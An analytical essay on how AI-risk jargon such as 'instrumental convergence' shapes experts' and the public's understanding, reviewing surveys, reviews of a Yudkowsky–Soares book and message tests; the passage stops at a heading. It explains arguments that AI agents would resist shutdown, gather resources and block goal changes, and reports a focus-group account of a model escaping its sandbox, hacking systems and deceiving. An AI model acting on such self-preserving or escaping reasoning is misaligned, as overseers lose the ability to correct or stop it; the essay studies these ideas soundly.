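In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", such as protecting themselves and acquiring resources, unless their designers counteracted them. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom generalized the idea as the "instrumental convergence thesis", which holds that some intermediate goals help an agent reach almost any final goal (one it pursues for its own sake), so many intelligent agents will probably pursue those intermediate goals.

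Two of Bostrom's examples of a final goal are calculating the decimals of pi forever and counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. An agent with either goal can't continue its work after a shutdown, so if it can plan ahead, it has a reason to avoid one, even if it doesn't value survival itself. Extra computers would also help the first agent calculate more digits and the second run more counting machines. Most goals require physical and computational resources, as Omohundro noted in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), and more resources usually allow a better result.

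For staying in operation, the thesis amounts to saying that the following holds for a wide range of goals and situations:

$$P(\text{goal achieved} \mid \text{agent keeps running}) > P(\text{goal achieved} \mid \text{agent stops})$$

The inequality can fail. Suppose the sand counter has an 80% chance of finishing its count, and its owners want to replace it with a newer machine that has a 95% chance. Shutting down the old machine then makes the count more likely to succeed, so it has no reason to resist. Bostrom similarly argues that a software agent that can copy itself may care little whether any particular copy survives, as long as something with the same goal carries on.

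A modest goal doesn't necessarily prevent the problem. Bostrom imagines an agent that only has to make 32 paperclips. It could then keep acquiring resources to check repeatedly that there really are 32. Each check is worth less than the last, but the agent will continue if it has nothing better to do and checking has no downside.

Philosophers also disagree about what the argument assumes. Sharadin points out in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that it needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. Raising the probability of success, as in the inequality above, is only one such account. Few readers would question the word "promote", so it is "sneaky" jargon inside the explanation of a more obviously technical term.

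Bostrom chose the longer name because he thought "AI drive", which he granted was short and evocative, suggested that the system feels an urge the way a person feels hunger. He observed that people don't have a drive to fill out their tax returns, though doing so helps them with many of their other goals.

"Power-seeking" is a plainer term with nearly the same meaning, and a newcomer can guess roughly what it means. It describes the behaviour but leaves out the reason for it, which is that the same means are useful for very different goals. It may also suggest ambition, which neither the pi calculator nor the sand counter needs. The term fits some of Bostrom's examples poorly. He argues that agents would have a reason to stop anyone from changing their final goals, which most people wouldn't call seeking power.

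### What 111 experts knew and what they believed

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts which terms they knew. ("P(doom)" is insiders' shorthand for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) He emailed the survey to 1,090 people, and about 10% responded. Most of those he contacted had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. He also wrote to about 100 PhD students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts, and AI safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship programme where he was working. Graduate coursework in machine learning or a year of professional experience was enough to qualify as an expert, which is a generous definition.

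Participants rated their familiarity with four alignment terms and four machine learning terms on a five-point scale from "Never heard of it" to "Know it well". The table shows how many chose "Never heard of it" or "Heard of it", the two lowest options. It leaves out "machine learning algorithms", which everyone knew.

| Term | Rough meaning | Never heard of it, or only heard of it |
| --- | --- | --- |
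| AI alignment problem | Making AI systems reliably pursue what people intend | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | Supervising AI systems that are more capable than people | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | Agents with different goals seek some of the same means | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | What humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed | 77% |
| Logistic regression | A basic statistical method for sorting things into categories | 2% |
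| Empirical risk minimization | Choosing the model with the lowest average error on the training data | 43% |
| Markov random fields | A way to represent which variables depend on one another | 41% |

A further 21% said they knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, which leaves about 16% who knew a little. Field writes in his abstract that only 21% "had heard of" the term, but in his table at least 37% knew a little or more. The share who had heard of it is probably higher, because the 63% includes people who knew only the name.

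More than four in ten participants were also unfamiliar with empirical risk minimization. Many machine learning researchers use this method every day, and some of them presumably don't know its textbook name, so unfamiliarity with a term is weak evidence that a researcher doesn't know the concept.

Even very common terms can be unfamiliar to people at a specialist conference. In *My hobby*, the blogger nablatheta describes stopping 38 people at NeurIPS in 2024 to ask what "AGI" stands for. Only 63% answered "artificial general intelligence", and one person guessed "Amazon general intelligence". With so few people, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about half to more than three quarters. The question tested only the acronym, so some of those who got it wrong may have known the idea of a machine with broad, human-like abilities.

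Field's survey contains a more direct sign that people can accept an idea without knowing its name. It asked participants whether they agreed that "self-preservation and control drives will spontaneously emerge" in sufficiently advanced AI systems. In the whole sample, 51% agreed, although 63% were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence. If the same people answered both questions, the two groups must overlap by at least

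$$63\% + 51\% - 100\% = 14\%$$

So at least one participant in seven accepted the statement while knowing nothing about the term beyond its name, and the share could be as high as 51%.

However, the statement is only a rough translation of the thesis. It uses "drives", the word Bostrom avoided, and "spontaneously emerge" suggests that the behaviour appears by itself, whereas Bostrom argues that it follows from planning. A participant might agree for another reason, such as that chatbots learn from the writing of people who fear death. Another might accept Bostrom's reasoning but reject the word "spontaneously".

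An earlier set of interviews, which used better wording, supports the contrast. In February and March 2022 Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, talked with 97 AI researchers, nearly all of them chosen from submissions to two large conferences. Gates described an AI chief executive that sees its plans will fail if people shut it down, and so avoids being shut down. The interviewees then judged the argument that highly intelligent systems would have an incentive to avoid shutdown and that this is dangerous. Of the 91 who responded, 55 called the argument valid at some point in the conversation, but this count is lenient because many also called it invalid at some point.

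Gates's second argument was that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended. Here too, 55 people called the argument valid at some point, and 30 of them had not heard of AI alignment before. Not knowing the field's name did not mean that these 30 people rejected its central concern.

In an older survey, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) defined AI safety for machine learning researchers before asking their opinion. The definition covered work on making systems more robust, more trustworthy and more likely to do what their operator wants. Given that definition, 68% wanted the field to give safety a higher priority, compared with 47% in a similar survey in 2016. Concern may have grown, but the surveys defined safety differently, so part of the rise may come from the wording. A broad definition makes agreement easier, since a researcher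 can want more robust software without worrying about superintelligence.

### Why people who know the terms worry more

Field found that participants who were less familiar with alignment terms were also less concerned. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −.23 with agreement that "catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated". He suggests that some scepticism may stem more from unfamiliarity with alignment research than from disagreement with its premises.

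He calls the link between familiarity and concern strong, but a correlation of −.23 is weak. Squaring it gives 0.05, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in opinion. With 111 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −.40 to −.05. The link looks stronger in percentages, since 15% of those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest.

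Cause and effect may also run the other way. People who already worry about AI have a reason to read about it and learn the vocabulary by doing so, while people who think the subject far-fetched are unlikely to read Bostrom.

The sample creates another difficulty because it includes safety researchers, who know the terms and worry about the risks as part of their job. They made up only 9.3% of it, but even a small group can produce a correlation if it differs enough from everyone else. Suppose that familiarity made no difference at all among the other participants. The correlation would then be

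$$r \approx \frac{p(1-p)\,\Delta_x\,\Delta_y}{s_x\,s_y}$$

where p is the safety researchers' share of the sample, Δx and Δy are the gaps between them and the rest in familiarity and in opinion, and the two s's are the standard deviations. From Field's figures, the gap in opinion is about −1.75 points and its standard deviation 1.19. If the safety researchers were two points more familiar with the term, and familiarity had a standard deviation of 1.3 (both guesses, though the second fits his percentages), the result is

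$$r \approx \frac{0.093 \times 0.907 \times 2 \times (-1.75)}{1.3 \times 1.19} \approx -0.19$$

About a dozen people or fewer could therefore account for most of the −.23 correlation. Recalculating it without them would show whether they did.

A third factor might also influence both knowledge and opinion. In *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*, Gates likewise found that interviewees who had heard of AI safety or alignment were somewhat more sympathetic to the arguments. But interviewees at higher-ranked universities also tended to be more sympathetic (an absolute rank correlation of 0.37), and senior researchers were more likely to have heard of both fields. People in some positions may meet more colleagues who discuss AI risk and take it seriously.

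Gates's interview invitation didn't mention AI safety, so the interviewees are less likely than Field's survey respondents to have taken part because the subject interested them. But the response rate was usually under 5%, and Gates thinks those who responded tended to be friendly, sociable people who had time or wanted the payment.

Field's averages for separate groups tell us more about where the disagreement lies. They run from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

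| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AI | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

Academics were nearly as likely as safety researchers to expect self-preservation drives, though 70% of them were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence. The groups differed much more on whether people could switch a system off and on how soon the question will matter. So most of their disagreement is about matters other than self-preservation, the claim closest to the term. Field could reply that the full argument connects self-preservation to the off switch, because a system that plans to stay in operation would also plan to avoid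 being switched off. Some academics may have accepted the drive without drawing that conclusion, and reading the argument might change their minds. But a writer can present the argument without using the term "instrumental convergence".

Field also randomly assigned participants one of four texts to read: an excerpt by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook; an essay by Bill Joy on the dangers of several technologies; a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner; or a WIRED article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Participants rated the same statements before and after reading. Concern rose slightly, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance.

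This is weak evidence against the idea that sceptics only need to hear the arguments. Only 87 participants reached the last part of the survey, or about 22 per reading if they were evenly spread, and each text took less than five minutes to read. The readings also didn't teach alignment vocabulary. When asked what was wrong with them, two participants raised problems other than difficult words. One complained, "There is no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events," and the other objected to extrapolating from a graph.

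Longer conversations may do more. Five to six months after the 40-to-60-minute interviews, Gates asked interviewees whether the conversations had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 51% said yes. Without a comparison group, it is unclear how many would have changed their minds anyway, and some may have said yes to be polite. But unlike readers of a glossary, interviewees could raise objections and get answers.

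Some people understand the argument and reject it. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reduced it to the example of a chess robot that should try to stay on because it can't play chess when it is off. He writes that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble with this, but that "very smart people" kept arguing against it, and that audience members at some of his older lectures stood up red in the face. A blogger in a Dutch university project had read Omohundro's paper and could summarise it, but dismissed the idea in Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018). Many of Gates's interviewees objected that developers wouldn't set up a system's training objective in a way that created such incentives, or that human overseers would step in. Alignment writers have replies to both objections, but giving the thesis a plainer name would not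 answer either one.

Newer research could measure knowledge of the argument separately from knowledge of its name. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a survey at a Harvard event, asked people how much they had "heard or read about arguments" that advanced AI could pose an existential risk. Someone who knows the chess robot example but not the term "instrumental convergence" could truthfully answer "a great deal", but would count as unfamiliar in Field's survey.

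### Researchers who prefer their own jargon

In a small pilot in 2022, Gates and Collin Burns showed several introductions to AI safety to 28 machine learning researchers, chosen at random from authors at three major conferences. The researchers rated on seven-point scales how much they liked each introduction, how far they agreed with it and how informative it was.

A series of blog posts by the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ranked highest overall. A talk by Gates and a piece by the language researcher Sam Bowman came next, followed by pieces by John Schulman and Stuart Russell. The participants tended not to like texts by Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith, although both are popular among people already concerned about AI risk. They generally preferred more technical, less philosophical texts, usually written by machine learning researchers for their colleagues. In their comments,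 they asked for empirical evidence and complained about speculation and an emphasis on fears.

The alignment writers' vocabulary may have put the participants off, but the texts differed in too many other ways to be sure. Steinhardt and Bowman are machine learning researchers like the participants, and readers may find a remark insightful from a respected colleague that they would call speculative from a stranger. Status can't be the whole explanation, because Gates's talk did well even though Gates isn't an AI researcher. But the participants probably knew that Gates had also written the survey, which may have made them kinder.

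The texts also made different claims. Steinhardt says little in his posts about alignment or existential risk, which makes them easier to agree with. A reader could give them the highest rating on all three questions without changing their opinion of AI risk, and the pilot had no question about whether a text had changed anyone's mind. Twenty-eight people are also too few to rank texts with similar ratings reliably.

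The preference for less speculation may not be fixed either. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, reports that concrete scenario forecasts such as *AI 2027* have gained traction among AI researchers. Such forecasts are speculative, but they specify what might happen and when.

What the pilot does suggest is that an outsider with jargon of their own may want different technical language, and not necessarily less of it. This would fit the hint from the health forum experiment that readers find language more believable when it suits its audience. A writer who wants to explain instrumental convergence to specialists in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which systems learn from rewards, might put it like this:

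> For most reward functions, an optimal policy avoids terminal states that cut off future reward.

A "policy" is a system's rule for choosing actions, and a "terminal state" is one that ends the task, such as a shutdown. For a lay reader, this wording is no better than "instrumental convergence", but a specialist can start checking it at once, for example by asking how the writer counts "most" reward functions or objecting that training rarely produces an optimal policy. Those are good objections, and they are harder to raise against "instrumental convergence" because neither assumption appears in the term.

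The translation has to suit the reader, though. Machine learning is broad, and about four in ten of Field's participants didn't know Markov random fields, which have been in machine learning textbooks for decades. A researcher who works on image recognition may go a year without using "policy" or "terminal state". For a mixed audience of machine learning researchers, it may still be better to start with the chess robot, then give the technical version for those who want to argue with it.

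## Plain-language versions of the AI risk argument and their public reception

Some alignment writers have tried to avoid most of their jargon. The best-known attempt is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that Yudkowsky founded. They argue that an AI far more capable than people would kill everyone if a company built it with anything like today's methods. They wrote for readers who know nothing about AI. The publisher describes the book on Apple Books as a New York Times bestseller and one of The New Yorker's and The Guardian's best books of 2025.

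The book's reception can show what readers still object to when most of the jargon is gone, but not how much the plain wording helped, because no jargon-filled edition exists for comparison.

### An idea without its name

Insiders use the term "orthogonality thesis" for the claim that a mind's intelligence doesn't determine its goals. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* quotes Bostrom's formulation, in which intelligence and final goals are "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". Orthogonal axes are at right angles, so you can't infer the position on one from the position on the other. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an explanation in insiders' terms, describes a space of possible AI designs, some of which make paperclips and some of which are nice.

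In his favourable *Book Review*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that Yudkowsky and Soares never use the word "orthogonality" in their book. Instead, they ask how anyone could tell whether a person has steered successfully. A driver who ends up at a supermarket has succeeded if they wanted groceries, but failed if they were trying to reach an emergency room. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that intelligent minds can steer towards different destinations "through no defect of their intelligence".

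Readers can follow this example without knowing any geometry, but it supports a weaker claim than Bostrom's. He holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. The example shows only that capable drivers can want to go to different places, both of which are ordinary destinations. Someone who thinks a very intelligent mind would come to care about morality could accept the example and still reject Bostrom's thesis. Yudkowsky and Soares argue elsewhere in the book that AIs could have much stranger goals, but a reader who accepts the supermarket example may not notice that this claim needs further argument.

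The authors keep some technical terms but explain them in the text, so readers don't have to open a definition, as participants in the Ohio State experiment did. For example, they describe the problem of making AIs want the complicated things that humans want before they mention the "AI alignment problem". According to *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), they avoid "artificial general intelligence" because of "how much people disagree about what it means".

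The everyday word "want" is more of a problem for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book says that a chess program "wants" to win, meaning that it behaves as though it did, which makes "want" a piece of "sneaky" jargon. New Scientist's reviewer disputed this use of the word, according to Mowshowitz's *Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Anyone Dies*. His *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes an objection by Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of current AI, that existing systems have shown no malice. But the book predicts that an AI will destroy people because it is indifferent to them and has other uses for their atoms, not because it is malicious. Marcus may have had other reasons for reading the book as he did, but "want" does suggest feelings that a technical term might not.

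### What the reviewers disliked

Several readers praised the book's language. Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, called it "clearly written", and the technology executive Emmett Shear said it used "plain and easy-to-follow terms". Both remarks come from the book's promotional website, but Shear's is more informative because he also says he disagrees "quite strongly" with Yudkowsky. The journalist Timothy Lee, another sceptic, thought the book surprisingly well written.

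Complaints about vocabulary were rare, and one was mistaken. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher quoted by Mowshowitz, says The New York Times criticized the book for not defining "superintelligence" and "intelligence", but the definitions are on pages 4 and 20. Shakeel Hashim, who agrees that the risk is serious, makes a better complaint in Transformer's *Book Review*. He says the book doesn't adequately explain "chains-of-thought" (the reasoning a model writes out before answering) or "distillation" (training one model on the outputs of another).

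Hashim thinks the style is a bigger problem than the content. He calls the sentences tortuous and the tone smug, and quotes a clause about Sable, the AI in the book's fictional scenario: "the researchers could not make it be true, that Sable would get…" Every word in it except the name is common, so replacing jargon doesn't guarantee that a text will feel easy to read.

The parables that open each chapter of the book annoyed several critics. In her Washington Post review, excerpted in the Las Vegas Review-Journal as *Could AI be a truly apocalyptic threat?*, Grace Byron credits the book with mostly avoiding the niche ideas associated with LessWrong, but says the parables "sometimes read like gibberish, talking both down and up to the reader". One parable uses alien birds that care about the number of stones in their nests to illustrate how an intelligent creature could have values unlike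 ours. In *The end is nigh*, his review for The Spectator, Ball (2025) complains that this lesson takes six pages and compares the parables to "a school play about road safety", but he says the book "deftly" explains how current AI models work.

Other reviewers were harsher. In extracts collected on Book Marks, Stephen Marche of The New York Times likens the book to "a Scientology manual", and Adam Becker of The Atlantic finds it "simultaneously condescending and shallow". In the health forum experiment, readers thought writers who used jargon cared less about others. Readers who feel talked down to may think the same of a writer who uses plain words, though no one has measured this for the book.

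Many critics objected mainly to the argument. Kraus praises the "persuasive prose" but considers the thesis unproven, because the authors don't settle how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would defeat humanity, or what will happen before anyone builds one. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), whose critics have told them that their AI work will destroy the world, looked for evidence and found "vague theoretical arguments" illustrated with parables and analogies.

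| Complaint | Example | Would simpler words help? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vocabulary | The authors don't explain distillation (Transformer) | Yes, or a short definition |
| Sentences and tone | Tortuous and smug (Transformer) | Not much, since most of the words are already simple |
| Parables | They talk "both down and up" (Las Vegas Review-Journal) | No |
| Length | Five pages on nuclear reactors and Chernobyl (Transformer) | No, and definitions would add to it |
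| Argument | Three unsettled questions (Kraus) | No, though they make the gaps easier to find |

Collier, a self-described rationalist who worries about superintelligent AI, writes in *More Was Possible* that the book is more accessible than its authors' earlier work but "significantly less coherent". Her main example is "fast takeoff", the insiders' term for a sharp jump from AI that is less capable than people to AI that is far more capable. She says the book gives the idea two sentences in the introduction, though she thinks the case for near-certain extinction depends on it. If progress were gradual, she argues, people could learn from the failures of weaker systems.

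Mowshowitz replies that the book argues only about what would follow if someone built a superintelligence, and that its fictional AI takes over without such a jump. Yudkowsky also told Collier that his arguments don't depend on fast takeoff. A newcomer who had read only the book would have trouble joining this dispute. When writers drop a term, they may also drop the premise it stands for, and readers then have no name to look up. Collier recommends that newcomers read Yudkowsky's old blog posts, which use the jargon, for what she calls "the real argument".

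Plain wording also didn't separate the authors from their community, because readers who already knew their background didn't need jargon to make the connection. Byron discusses LessWrong and its fringe ideas before she turns to the book's argument, and Ball mentions Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction.

Most of these critics write for a living or follow AI closely. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, another semi-outsider review* gives a different view, from a self-described lay reader in Spain. The reviewer found the book clear and its parables helpful, and came away taking the risk more seriously, but was "not persuaded". The reviewer doubted the book's authors because they don't train or test frontier models, and objected that they cite experts who agree with them while treating the rest of the field as deluded. So a text can be easy to understand without making its authors credible.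 This is only one person, who had attended online rationalist training and posted the review on LessWrong, so a typical buyer of the book might react differently.

### A Harvard audience before and after a talk

Soares presented the book's argument at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Harvard's Division of Science, the Harvard Library and the Harvard Book Store hosted the event. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, discussed objections for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, and then took questions from the audience. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after the event. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that 89 of about 180 attendees completed both parts of the survey.

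Participants chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. The mean, calculated from the midpoints of the ranges, rose less, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most participants (61%) didn't change their answer, while 29 people raised it and 6 lowered it.

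People who had heard less about the subject moved more. The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about it.

| Prior familiarity | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Mean change (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

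In the first row, nine people produced the whole change, so on average each of them moved by

$$\frac{12}{0.60} = 20 \text{ points}$$

which is one step between the middle ranges. The fall among the self-described experts comes from two people and could easily be chance.

Before the event, familiarity with the arguments was not significantly related to the estimates, but in Field's survey, experts who knew more alignment terms were more worried. The difference may be due to the audience, because people with little interest in AI risk are unlikely to attend an event about a book with this title, however much they know.

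That self-selection severely limits the result, because a talk that persuades this audience might not persuade people who would never have attended. Attendees' median estimate was already about 50% when they arrived, whereas AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. Before the talk, 93% of attendees agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey.

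The survey also had no comparison group, and some people may have given higher answers because they thought the speaker would want them to. Kestin and Soares asked about prior familiarity only after the event, when an hour of discussion could have changed how much people thought they had known. The people who had known only a little became more confident in their estimates, by 0.80 points on a five-point scale, but the survey didn't test understanding, so it's unclear whether they understood the argument or only felt that they did.

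### Whether strangers can tell a good argument from an irrelevant one

Katja Grace and Nathan Young tested short written arguments about AI risk on people who hadn't sought them out. They call the survey small and "scrappy" and name no outside funder in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* (2024), published by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. Across four polls, about 570 Americans estimated the probability that very advanced AI would cause extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one argument, and then estimated it again. They also rated how compelling the argument was from 1 to 5 and answered the question "Do you understand this argument?"

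One of the eleven arguments in the main poll was a control. It had the same introduction about a threat to humanity as the others, but argued only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. Participants rated it the third most compelling.

This result may not mean that the real arguments are unconvincing. If the 500 people in the main poll were divided evenly among the arguments, only about 45 read each one, and every average fell between 2 and 3, so chance could have changed the order considerably. Participants may also have found the control argument convincing about music, not about extinction. It was third worst at raising estimates of the danger, which suggests that some of them noticed it had little to do with extinction.

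The question about understanding is the most relevant to jargon, but Grace doesn't discuss the answers in her post. The data are public, so another researcher could check whether people who said they understood an argument were more likely to change their estimates.

The results depended heavily on how the arguments were presented. In the first poll, Grace and Young listed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates while 7 raised them. When they removed the counterarguments for the main poll, 20% of participants raised their estimates and 15% lowered them. The average rise for the real arguments was about 1.3 percentage points.

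The appeal to expert opinion did worst at raising estimates. A commenter on the post suggests this was because the appeal used 5% as an example of the probability that experts assign to extinction. Participants' own estimates had a median of 11% and a mean of 24%, so many of them may have concluded that experts were less worried than they were themselves.

### Jobs, children and an escaped model

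*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) compared six themes using 18 short messages about AI. In October 2025, 1,063 Americans saw the messages in sets of four and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst. The researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and name no separate funder.

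The researchers conclude that people respond to dangers they can relate to their own lives. But each theme had only three messages, so a single badly worded one could drag down the average. For example, a mental health message about AI as a therapist did so poorly that leaving it out raised the theme's average to about zero, the neutral point. The method also measures only relative preference, so a message that people found fairly persuasive could still come last if the others were stronger.

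Warnings about catastrophe did better in focus groups when they included a real event. In July and August 2026, Engagious, an opinion research firm, tested scripts on conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial to show how they felt about what they were hearing. The firm doesn't name a client or give the number of participants. According to its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the first script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

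For the August groups, Engagious replaced the three men's warnings with a simple account of an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An OpenAI model had escaped its "sandbox", an isolated test environment, then hacked others and acted deceptively. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the change had a sizable persuasive effect and made catastrophic risks seem plausible.

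However, the firm also changed other parts of the script. It replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that AI is dehumanizing, and it acknowledged that the risks sound like science fiction. It also didn't assign people to the two scripts at random. Still, the result is consistent with the AI Impacts survey, in which appeals to expert opinion did poorly. Participants could also follow the story without knowing what Hugging Face does, which suggests that an unfamiliar name or two needn't make a message ineffective.

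### Testing the wording itself

None of these tests compares the same argument with and without jargon. Grace and Young varied the argument, Trippenbach and colleagues varied the theme and persuasive tactic, and Engagious replaced one kind of evidence with another. At Harvard, everyone heard the same talk. Trippenbach and colleagues call for controlled studies of other ways to present AI risk.

The reviews suggest that such a study should separate the effect of plain words from that of parables, because Yudkowsky and Soares used both. A researcher could write four versions of the argument that intelligence doesn't determine goals. Two would use the term "orthogonality thesis" and two would use plain words, with one of each pair opening with the birds and their stones. All four would have to make an equally strong claim, because a plain version that claimed less, as the supermarket example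 does, might persuade more people for that reason alone.

The study would need many more readers per version than Grace and Young had per argument. Suppose the true effect is 0.29 points on a seven-point scale, the size Cruz and Lombrozo found for jargon in social media posts, and ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 (a guess). For an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual .05 threshold, each of the two groups being compared needs about

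$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 1.5^2}{0.29^2} \approx 420 \text{ people}$$

Researchers would need a separate test for names such as "AI alignment", "AI safety" and "superintelligence". Alignment is only one part of AI safety, so a group asked about "AI safety" might answer differently from a group asked about "AI alignment" because they had different problems in mind. Researchers could avoid this by giving both groups the same definition under different names. A third group could see only the name and write down what they think it means, which would show what readers assume when a writer doesn't explain the term.

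## The dispute among alignment writers over their own vocabulary

Alignment writers have argued for years about whether their vocabulary harms them. The debate takes place mostly on LessWrong and on the forums of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good and funds much AI safety research. Most of the posts discuss these communities' vocabulary in general, not just alignment terms, and nearly all their evidence is personal experience.

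### Askell's six costs

The philosopher Amanda Askell, who later joined the AI company Anthropic, set out the case against new terms in *Against jargon* (2017). She uses "jargon" more narrowly than most researchers do, only for new terms whose drawbacks outweigh their benefits in the setting where people use them. "Equitable relief" is a useful term between two lawyers, but it may be jargon when a politician says it to voters. Nobody can defend jargon by this definition, because it excludes any term whose benefits outweigh its drawbacks. People can still disagree about which terms are jargon, and for which readers.

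Askell's example of a bad term is "glopping", an invented word for debating an issue when one participant feels emotional or defensive. The advice to avoid such debates is old, but "avoid glopping" sounds like a new idea, and people feel they must refer to it whenever they give the advice. Askell compares this to patenting something one didn't invent. She would prefer "emotionally charged debating", which is longer but gives someone who hasn't seen the term before roughly the right impression.

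The table lists her six costs with the nearest experimental evidence.

| Cost | Nearest evidence | Still untested |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The community is harder to join | Jargon lowered readers' interest in science (Ohio State) | Whether fewer people join |
| Outsiders feel alienated | Jargon readers identified less with the science community (Ohio State) | Whether the feeling lasts |
| Insiders and outsiders struggle to talk and doubt each other's competence | Employees who struggled with workplace jargon were less likely to ask for or share information | Whether insiders underrate people who don't know the terms |
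| A term hides an imprecise concept | None | Whether people who share a term mean the same thing by it |
| A term gives its inventor undue ownership of an old idea | None | Whether readers credit the inventor |
| A term makes an idea seem more important than it is | Jargon made circular explanations more satisfying (Princeton and Lisbon) | Whether a name alone makes an idea seem important |

The last row is a looser match than it looks, because the mechanisms differ. Readers in the Princeton and Lisbon experiments seemed to assume that an unknown word filled a gap in an explanation. Askell's idea is that naming something implies that people will need to refer to it again.

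There are examples of the fourth cost but no experiments on it. "Inner alignment" changed its meaning within three years, so researchers could have agreed on a sentence containing it while disagreeing about what the sentence meant. MichaelA (2020), in *3 suggestions about jargon in EA*, gives "existential risk" as another example. Bostrom's definition includes any permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, but some writers use the term to mean only extinction. Another forum writer reports that people disagree more often when the writer deliberately avoids jargon. If that is typical, some of the apparent agreement among insiders comes from their shared words.

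MichaelA also describes a case close to a linguistic patent. An experienced effective altruist explained a very common economics idea to a newcomer who had studied economics, and called it a "concept from EA". The newcomer found this strange and off-putting.

Askell thinks people have bad reasons to coin terms as well as good ones, since a new term can be satisfying, mark its user as an insider and make an idea look more credible. Thomas Kwa admitted in a comment on Wiblin's *When you shouldn't use EA jargon and how to avoid it* (2020) that he sometimes used jargon because he liked feeling clever, wanted to signal that he was an insider, or wanted to obscure his ideas "so people can't challenge them".

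### A deep text or an empty one

*The Incomprehensibility Bluff*, a LessWrong post, is about Kwa's last motive. A speaker whom people can't understand may know far more than they do or may be talking nonsense. Listeners who can't tell the difference rely on other clues, such as the speaker's qualifications and confidence, and readers also rely on how sophisticated the language is. A writer can exploit this by being unintelligible on purpose. Bluffers are also harder to challenge politely, because saying that a theory makes no sense is ruder than saying that it is wrong.

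Commenters objected that this leaves out more innocent explanations, namely that the reader may not know the terms or the writer may be bad at explaining. The post's author accepted the first point and reworded the opening. Another commenter, who often explains technical work to non-technical colleagues, thought that bluffs were a small minority of cases.

The experiments support the claim that a bluff could work. Lay readers found circular explanations more satisfying when the researchers added meaningless jargon. But they still gave these explanations low scores, and the experiments can't show how often real writers bluff. Nothing in the thread shows that alignment writers bluff more than anyone else.

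The author recommends asking for a simple explanation and, if none comes, saying openly that the theory doesn't make sense, so that others feel free to agree. One commenter says it is better to ask for a simple example of a mathematical object, such as a "Wasabi space" (a term the commenter made up), or for a prediction from a physical theory. "Mesa-optimizer" passes this test because Hubinger and colleagues can give the example of the agent that learned to find red doors.

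A question like this works in a conversation or a comment thread, but someone reading an article a friend sent them usually has nobody to ask. They can ask a chatbot to define the terms, but it might give a sensible meaning to a sentence whose author had none in mind.

### What insiders gain

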